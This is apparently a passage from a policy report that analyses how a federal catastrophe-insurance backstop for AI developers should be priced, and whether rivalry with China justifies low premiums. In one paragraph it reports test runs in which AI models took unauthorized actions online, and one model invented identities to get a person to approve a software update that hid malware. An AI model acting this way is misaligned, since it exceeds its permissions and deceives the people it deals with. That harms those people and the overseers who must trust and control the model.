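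The bonds could not replace a backstop soon. Even $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and the article's hoped-for amount for later years is $3 billion to $5 billion. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide about 0.5 percent of cyber coverage, because investors must put up the full amount in advance. They also doubt that investors could judge risks that developers understand much better. But a small bond could help price a large public layer. If Congress required each developer to sell one, the government could compare its own rate with a market rate and would have to explain why it charged less.

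| Proposal | Retention | Who pays above it | Price of that coverage | Liability cap | What firms owe in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout (2024) | Compulsory private insurance, amount not set | Government | Expected loss, estimated by survey | Yes, amount not set | Fee per training run, survey answers |
| Trout and colleagues | About $500 million in the nuclear model | Industry pool, then government | Premium optional | None stated | Possibly security and transparency rules |
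| CSIS | About $500 million | Industry pool, then government | Not stated | None stated | Contributions to the pool |
| AI Frontiers | Not stated | Bond investors, up to $500 million at first | 10 to 14 percent a year | None stated | Audits and public risk data |

### Whether an unused backstop costs nothing

Abraham and Sharkey predict that insurers will sell AI coverage, but they don't predict that AI disasters won't happen. Even if private insurers offered all the coverage CSIS wants below the federal layer, one very large accident could exceed it and trigger the backstop. This weakens CSIS's argument that the backstop is worth preparing even if Abraham and Sharkey are right, because then it "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing."

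The statement also wrongly equates what a program has paid out with what it costs. Suppose a federal layer covers $50 billion in losses above the private insurance and the industry pool and, for simplicity, that a disaster uses either all of it or none.

| Yearly chance of a full payout | Break-even premium | Premium at the bond article's multiple | Chance of no payout in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
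| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $250 million to $350 million | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $25 million to $35 million | 99.9% |

At odds of 1 in 1,000, the backstop would almost certainly pay nothing in its first ten years, and officials could truthfully report that it had cost nothing, even though its expected cost over the decade was $500 million. The proposals leave so much unsettled that the premium could reasonably be anything from $5 million to $3.5 billion a year, as the table shows.

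A more generous reading is that Congress would write the law but not activate it unless private coverage failed. Until then, the program would cost only what it took to prepare, because it would promise no coverage. But without that promise, it would not give insurers or lenders the confidence that CSIS wants a backstop to provide. If they treated it as a promise anyway, the government would be under pressure to honor it without having collected a premium.

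Trout and colleagues write that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue, and they offer this as a reason to copy the program. Like the airline program's profits, this revenue does not show that the price was high enough. A large reactor paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of coverage. If the yearly chance of a full payout had been 1 in 1,000, the break-even premium would have been $500,000, more than five times the fee. The government would still have had a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 reactor-years without a claim and keeping $90 million in fees.

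The revenue shows that the program has not been a net cost to the government, which matters to people who oppose paying for it. But the revenue doesn't account for harm above the liability cap, and the years since the federal layer for large reactors ended can't be used to judge the original fee.

### What Congress is considering

No bill to create an AI backstop appears to have reached Congress by early December 2026. CSIS found that the federal government had taken no position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract, and that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office had no national picture of which AI losses businesses can't insure. The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would make large AI developers hire licensed verification organizations, with fines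 of up to $1 million per violation per day. CSIS's long description of the draft mentions no backstop.

State bills on verification could subsidize developers in another way. Under Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August, a company whose AI system passed verification would be presumed not liable for the harms the verification covered. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or concealed risks. If a company faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment, and the presumption defeated nine out of ten such claims, it would save the company an average of $900,000 a year. Like the nuclear liability cap, the presumption would leave victims with the loss, and the state would collect no premium for the protection. The argument for the presumption is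 that verification might make the systems safer, but nobody would have to compare that improvement with the value of the protection.

Recent federal proposals have focused more on making developers liable than on covering their losses. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, October 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a plan for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Anthropic has taken its own draft bill on AI safety and security to lawmakers (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

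Stronger liability would give developers more reason to ask for a backstop, just as the 1954 law gave nuclear companies more reason to ask for one. Congress could more easily charge for AI coverage if it set the pricing rule in the same law that created the liability, before any developer could make its next model conditional on a low price.

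## Whether rivalry with China would push an AI backstop toward low prices

Any plan to charge AI developers for catastrophe coverage will meet the objection that they are racing Chinese companies and can't afford the extra cost. The objection would have some force if China protected its own developers against catastrophe for little or nothing, but so far China has mostly helped technology companies insure against ordinary business losses.

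### What China has promised and what its insurers sell

In March 2026 four Chinese agencies published 20 measures to expand insurance for science and technology. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) described the measures as part of a drive for technological self-reliance. Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026) reports that the measures promise dedicated insurance products for AI and six other fields, including computer chips, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces. The losses it lists are the usual ones for a company bringing something new to market, such as wasted research spending, failed technology transfers, patent disputes and cyberattacks.

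CSIS also describes a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong area. Public money in such a reserve could hold premiums down, but CSIS gives no amount. The summary in law firm JT&N's *金诚同达保险新规速递2026年第一期(中英双语)* (2026) mentions neither reserves nor pilot zones. It lists the same three regions only as places for stronger insurance services, and it includes "market-based operation" among the policy's principles. The reserve is best treated as a plan rather than an existing fund that backs Chinese AI developers.

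The coverage on sale is new and fairly modest. In February 2025, *DeepSeek爆火背后 谁来为风险买单* (薛, 2025), an article in the *China Securities Journal*, described Chinese insurance for AI as almost nonexistent. The state-controlled insurer PICC now covers claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, used their likeness or damaged their reputation. In May 2026, 13 insurers formed an AI pool in Shenzhen (薛, *共保体加速落地*, 2026). It has six sub-pools for models, computing and uses such as self-driving vehicles. *China advances push for sectoral insurance pools* (CCPIT, 2026) says the March measures called for pools in strategically important fields where the risks are large or poorly spread. In November the Shenzhen pool published a map of AI risks meant to help insurers price them (第一财经, *全国首个“人工智能产业保险共同体”成立*, 2026).

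Official totals make China's technology insurance market look larger than it is. Xinhua reported that technology insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of coverage in 2025 and that premiums rose 44 percent. But a few big industrial customers can account for much of such a total. Shanghai's chip-industry pool alone covered 33 companies for 2.27 trillion yuan in one recent year, according to the city's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会). *2025 科技保险发展分析报告* (阎 and 邱, 2026), a report from a Beijing research institute, separately counts policies covering research, testing and intellectual property risks. Leading insurers' premiums for those policies had only reached the level of 100 million yuan, or about $14.5 million.

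### Subsidized premiums and catastrophe coverage

China does subsidize some premiums openly. *关于组织实施2025年首台（套）重大技术装备保险补偿政策的通知* (2025), a notice from the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) and two other agencies, sets out the country's older scheme for newly developed equipment. A manufacturer insures a machine on an official list, pays the full premium and can claim back up to 80 percent. The ministry limits the total subsidy to a share of the equipment's value. Manufacturers and insurers negotiate the rate, and the agencies encourage them to base it on how mature the technology is, how complex its use is and how many claims there have been.

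The subsidy weakens the incentive to make a safer machine but doesn't remove it. If a design change cut the premium from 1 million yuan to 500,000, a manufacturer receiving the maximum subsidy would save 100,000 yuan instead of 500,000. The government pays its share of the premium while the machines are still working, so the cost appears in the budget every year, and the insurer pays if a machine fails. An underpriced American backstop, by contrast, would involve little public spending until a disaster, then possibly an enormous bill.

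Other Chinese subsidies are smaller. Shanghai pays half the premium for clinical-trial and product liability policies, up to 500,000 yuan each, under 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于开展生物医药人体临床试验责任保险、产品责任保险工作的通知* (2025). In one year these policies covered 292 projects for a total of 1.47 billion yuan, or about $730,000 each. The city's technology-insurance subsidies that year averaged about $8,200 per recipient company.

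| Chinese measure | What it covers | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| New-equipment scheme | Quality and transport risks of new machines | Up to 80% of the premium |
| Shanghai medical liability subsidy | Clinical-trial and product claims | 50% of the premium, up to 500,000 yuan |
| PICC's generative AI policies | Intellectual property, likeness and reputation claims | None reported |
| Shenzhen AI pool | Models, computing and applications | None reported |
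| Risk reserve described by CSIS | Losses in priority fields | Amount not stated |

None of these is known to include a government promise to pay an AI developer's liability above a set amount, as an American backstop would. The Shenzhen pool comes closest, because pools exist to take on risks too large for one insurer. An executive at China Re, a state-owned reinsurer, gave 薛 the example of a computing center, where one event could destroy expensive equipment, interrupt customers' business and spread through shared networks. But in the same article Wei Li, a finance professor at Renmin University, recommended premium subsidies and a public compensation fund, which suggests that China had neither on a useful scale.

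Beijing might still pay after a catastrophe. It controls PICC and other large insurers, so it would bear part of their losses as an owner. It has also reportedly promised unlimited coverage for commercial launches above $100 million. An American lawmaker could reasonably worry that China would do the same for AI, but could not point to an existing Chinese program for the United States to match.

China also uses insurance to impose costs. JT&N describes a January 2026 policy that aims to have a basic system of compulsory liability insurance for drone operators by 2027. Drones are another industry that China wants to expand.

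### The argument for charging little

An advocate of cheap coverage could argue as follows:

1. AI is a strategic industry, and the United States must stay ahead of China.
2. Companies build and adopt AI more slowly if they can't insure it.
3. China's government makes sure that its companies can.
4. A premium based on risk would hold American companies back.
5. A low premium has no visible cost until there is a disaster.

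So Congress should create a backstop and charge little for it.

CSIS gives the fullest version of the first three steps. It calls AI insurance policy "a form of AI industrial policy" and says the United States must take it seriously to keep its lead. It asks which country's companies can use AI widely "without carrying the residual risk themselves." But a low premium would only move more of that risk to taxpayers.

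CSIS itself does not ask for a low premium. It wants federal money to sit "above industry capital rather than in place of it," so that developers and insurers still lose money in a disaster. It also repeats a warning from Trout and colleagues' industry report that the federal terrorism program works as a subsidy and has weakened firms' incentive to take care. A flat, cheap premium would not reward customers for managing AI well, and CSIS sees such rewards as part of how insurance speeds up adoption.

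### Whether missing coverage slows AI

CSIS uses oil tankers to illustrate the power of insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured tankers, so Iran's exports fell sharply. A lack of insurance can stop an industry when someone with control over it requires coverage, as ports do with tankers and lenders do with airlines.

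Reactor builders in the 1950s said they would stop work unless Congress acted. AI developers have faced no comparable barrier. OpenAI has kept building with about $300 million of reported coverage while facing claims for billions. It and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers that a company owns and funds to cover itself. A captive does little to spread the risk, but a company that considers one is preparing to continue without public help.

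The problem is more serious for businesses that use AI. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that paid $1 million a year and lost $30 million in malpractice suits over the model's advice could recover at most $1 million from OpenAI. The clinic's own insurer may not pay either. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded.

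Such gaps could well slow adoption, but they are mostly in the lower layers of loss, which a catastrophe backstop would not cover. A backstop might help indirectly, because insurers fear that one faulty model could produce claims on thousands of policies, and they might sell more ordinary coverage if the government took the extreme losses. That is a good argument for a backstop, but insurers would need it to be reliable more than cheap. In the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for explicit coverage of generative AI.

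CSIS also overstates the contrast with China when it says Chinese firms "face no such squeeze." The insurers 薛 interviewed describe much the same difficulties as American ones, including scarce loss records and technology that changes too fast to price. Chinese insurers also face fewer lawsuits, as CSIS acknowledges, so a low Chinese premium may simply reflect lower expected claims.

### What a full premium would cost developers

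A rough calculation can test the claim that a risk-based premium would hold developers back. Suppose five American developers split the premium for a $50 billion layer of federal coverage, and the government charges seven times the expected loss, the top of the range that investors might demand for an AI catastrophe bond. For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year.

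| Yearly chance of a full payout | Each developer's premium | Share of $20 billion in revenue | Share of $175 billion in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $700 million | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $70 million | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $7 million | 0.035% | 0.004% |

The revenue figure is a year old and the commitments may never be spent, but the premiums would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion. If a full payout has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, a Chinese competitor that paid no premium would have an advantage worth about a third of a percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Even the $700 million premium is less than half of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement.

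The premium is a heavy cost to developers only if disasters are quite likely. In that case, charging them less would not make the country safer or richer, because taxpayers would bear the difference.

Smaller developers have more reason to complain. The draft Great American AI Act counts a company as a large frontier developer once its yearly revenue passes $500 million. If premiums were split equally, a company just over that threshold would owe $70 million, or about 14 percent of its revenue, enough to discourage it from competing with the leaders. Congress could avoid this by basing each developer's premium on its own activity and safeguards. If Congress wanted more new companies, it could give them a fixed grant.

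The calculation covers only the federal layer. Developers would also have to buy private insurance and contribute to any industry pool, so their total cost might be considerably higher. But they would pay those other costs even if the federal layer were free.

### What an accident would do to the American lead

If AI is vital to national power, an AI disaster would damage that power. It could disable American infrastructure, turn the public against AI and lead Congress to restrict companies that had no part in the disaster. People who invoke the race with China usually consider how slowing down would weaken the United States, but not how a disaster would.

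Trout lists several reasons why AI developers may take too little care. One is that an "AI Three Mile Island" would harm the whole industry's reputation, not just that of the company responsible. Suppose an accident at one company cost each of five developers $10 billion in lost business. A safety measure that cut the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000 would be worth $50 million a year to the industry, but only $10 million to the company paying for it. Cheap coverage would further weaken that company's incentive to take care by relieving it of the victims' claims.

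Trout also thinks the race for market share distorts how developers spend their research money. If they neglect safety to get ahead, accidents become more likely and the break-even premium rises. Rivalry may therefore raise that premium while making politicians less willing to charge it.

Recent incidents make the danger less hypothetical, though they have done little harm. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. In one run, a model invented identities to persuade a person to approve a software update that concealed malware. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state group used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign. Weak safeguards in an American model can thus directly help China in its rivalry with the United States.

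These risks weaken the idea that national security favors cheap coverage. If better safeguards lowered a developer's premium, the developer would have a financial reason to protect the country's lead. Even a full premium might not prevent a disaster, though, especially if it did not depend on the developer's safeguards.

### Security has also been a reason for strictness

The US government has already imposed large costs on a leading American AI developer for security reasons. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the models, its two most advanced, on June 12 and could restore them on July 1. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earned half of it from two such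 models, losing them for 19 days would cost it about $520 million in revenue, more than seven years of premiums at $70 million a year.

The episode shows that an administration worried about China may tighten the terms for AI companies, but not that it would insist on a high premium. Officials can restrict a model quickly when they see a specific danger, whereas a premium is a steady charge for a disaster that may never happen. The restriction also lasted less than three weeks.

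President Trump's statements in November 2026 give mixed evidence. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). By that standard, an AI premium would be acceptable if it did little to slow American companies. A charge of a fraction of a percent of revenue should meet it, though opponents would probably call the charge a tax on winning the AI race.

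China is also moving toward stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If the standards are demanding and Beijing enforces them strictly, Chinese developers will have safety costs of their own, and American companies will find it harder to argue that a premium puts them at a disadvantage.

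### Free coverage without a backstop

Congress could also subsidize AI companies' catastrophe risk by capping what a developer owes after a disaster, without creating a fund to pay the rest. Large reactors now have a similar arrangement, with a liability cap but no federal layer of coverage above it. Supporters could say a cap helps the US keep pace with China at no cost to the Treasury. Victims would bear the losses above the cap, and there would be no premium to debate. Rivalry may therefore push Congress toward a cap even more than toward an underpriced backstop.

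Congress could also do nothing and leave everyone to guess whether it would pay after a disaster. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when the prospect of a bailout or subsidy limits what a company expects to lose. Suppose an uninsured AI disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $50 billion of harm beyond what the developer could pay. If there is a 60 percent chance that Congress would cover that amount, taxpayers already bear an expected cost of $30 million a year and collect no premium.

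A formal backstop covering the same $50 billion would have an expected cost of $50 million a year. Taxpayers would again bear $30 million of that if the premium were $20 million, but only $10 million if the premium were $40 million, which is still below break-even. So an underpriced backstop can cost taxpayers less than no backstop, provided it doesn't make disasters more likely.

How much a developer benefits from an expected rescue depends on who receives the money. If Congress compensates victims after the company has gone bankrupt, the shareholders still lose everything, so they have some reason to be careful. They have less reason if Congress keeps the company alive because the country needs its models, since they would then keep some of their investment. The argument that AI companies are too important to lose to China makes this kind of rescue more likely.

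### The OpenAI dispute of 2025

A dispute in November 2025 gave some idea of how Washington would respond to a request for public support, though it concerned financing, not accidents. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop" could help the company finance its enormous purchases of computing equipment. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI," because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed.

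Altman then said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building semiconductor factories in the United States.

A loan guarantee pays lenders if a borrower can't repay them, whatever the reason, while accident coverage pays people a company has harmed, even if the company is otherwise healthy. Sacks refused a loan guarantee, which would have been harder to hide. The federal budget would show its expected cost at the outset, but not that of accident coverage.

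The refusal shows that the race with China did not automatically entitle AI companies to public money. But Sacks's reasoning doesn't apply well to a catastrophe. Competitors can serve a developer's customers if it fails because of a bad business plan, but if its model causes $100 billion of damage, the victims will need compensation however many competitors are left. A shared technical flaw could also affect several developers at once.

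Altman had been more candid about this in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released the same week. When asked about government insurance like that for nuclear power, Altman said the federal government is in effect the insurer of last resort for anything that becomes big enough, whether or not anyone has written that down. He did not expect it to write actual policies for AI the way it had for nuclear power. Developers would then expect help without paying a premium, which is the situation Trout's term describes.

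### Signs of underpricing in a bill

A bill's pricing provisions are a better guide to whether it would underprice coverage than its stated purposes, because a bill could emphasize the race with China and still charge a fair price, or underprice coverage without mentioning China. Several pricing provisions from earlier American programs would be warning signs in an AI bill.

| Provision | Effect on the price | Earlier example |
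|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee in the law, with no way to revise it | It stays the same if the risk grows | Nuclear power, 1957 |
| A ceiling based on past premiums | It can't follow new evidence of danger | Airlines, 2002 |
| No premium, or one the agency may waive | Taxpayers bear the whole expected loss | Space launches, 1988 |
| A fee based only on size or computing power | Safer developers save nothing | Nuclear power, 1957 |
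| A federal layer that rises with inflation above a retention that doesn't | More of the risk becomes free each year | Space launches |
| A liability cap with no fund above it | Victims bear the loss and nobody pays a premium | Large reactors since 1982 |
| A price set before the study meant to inform it | The study comes too late to matter | Airlines, 2002 |

An AI bill could also tie the premium to what foreign governments charge. If it required the agency to keep American developers "competitive," developers could argue for a lower price whenever China announced a new subsidy, even if the risk had not fallen. Congress could reduce that pressure by requiring the agency to publish its estimate of the risk before applying any discount for competitiveness, and to list the discount separately.

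Even if the agency publishes no estimate, readers of a bill can work out what odds its price implies:

implied yearly chance of a full payout = yearly premium ÷ (size of the federal layer × pricing multiple)

The multiple is 1 for a break-even premium and 2 if the risk charge equals the expected loss. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a disaster uses either all of the layer or none. If developers together paid $10 million a year for $50 billion of coverage, the implied chance of a disaster each year would be 1 in 5,000 at a break-even price, or 1 in 10,000 with a risk charge equal to the expected loss. Members of Congress could then ask the agency's experts whether they believe a disaster is that unlikely. If the experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the break-even premium would be $50 million, and the bill would be giving developers at least $40 million a year.
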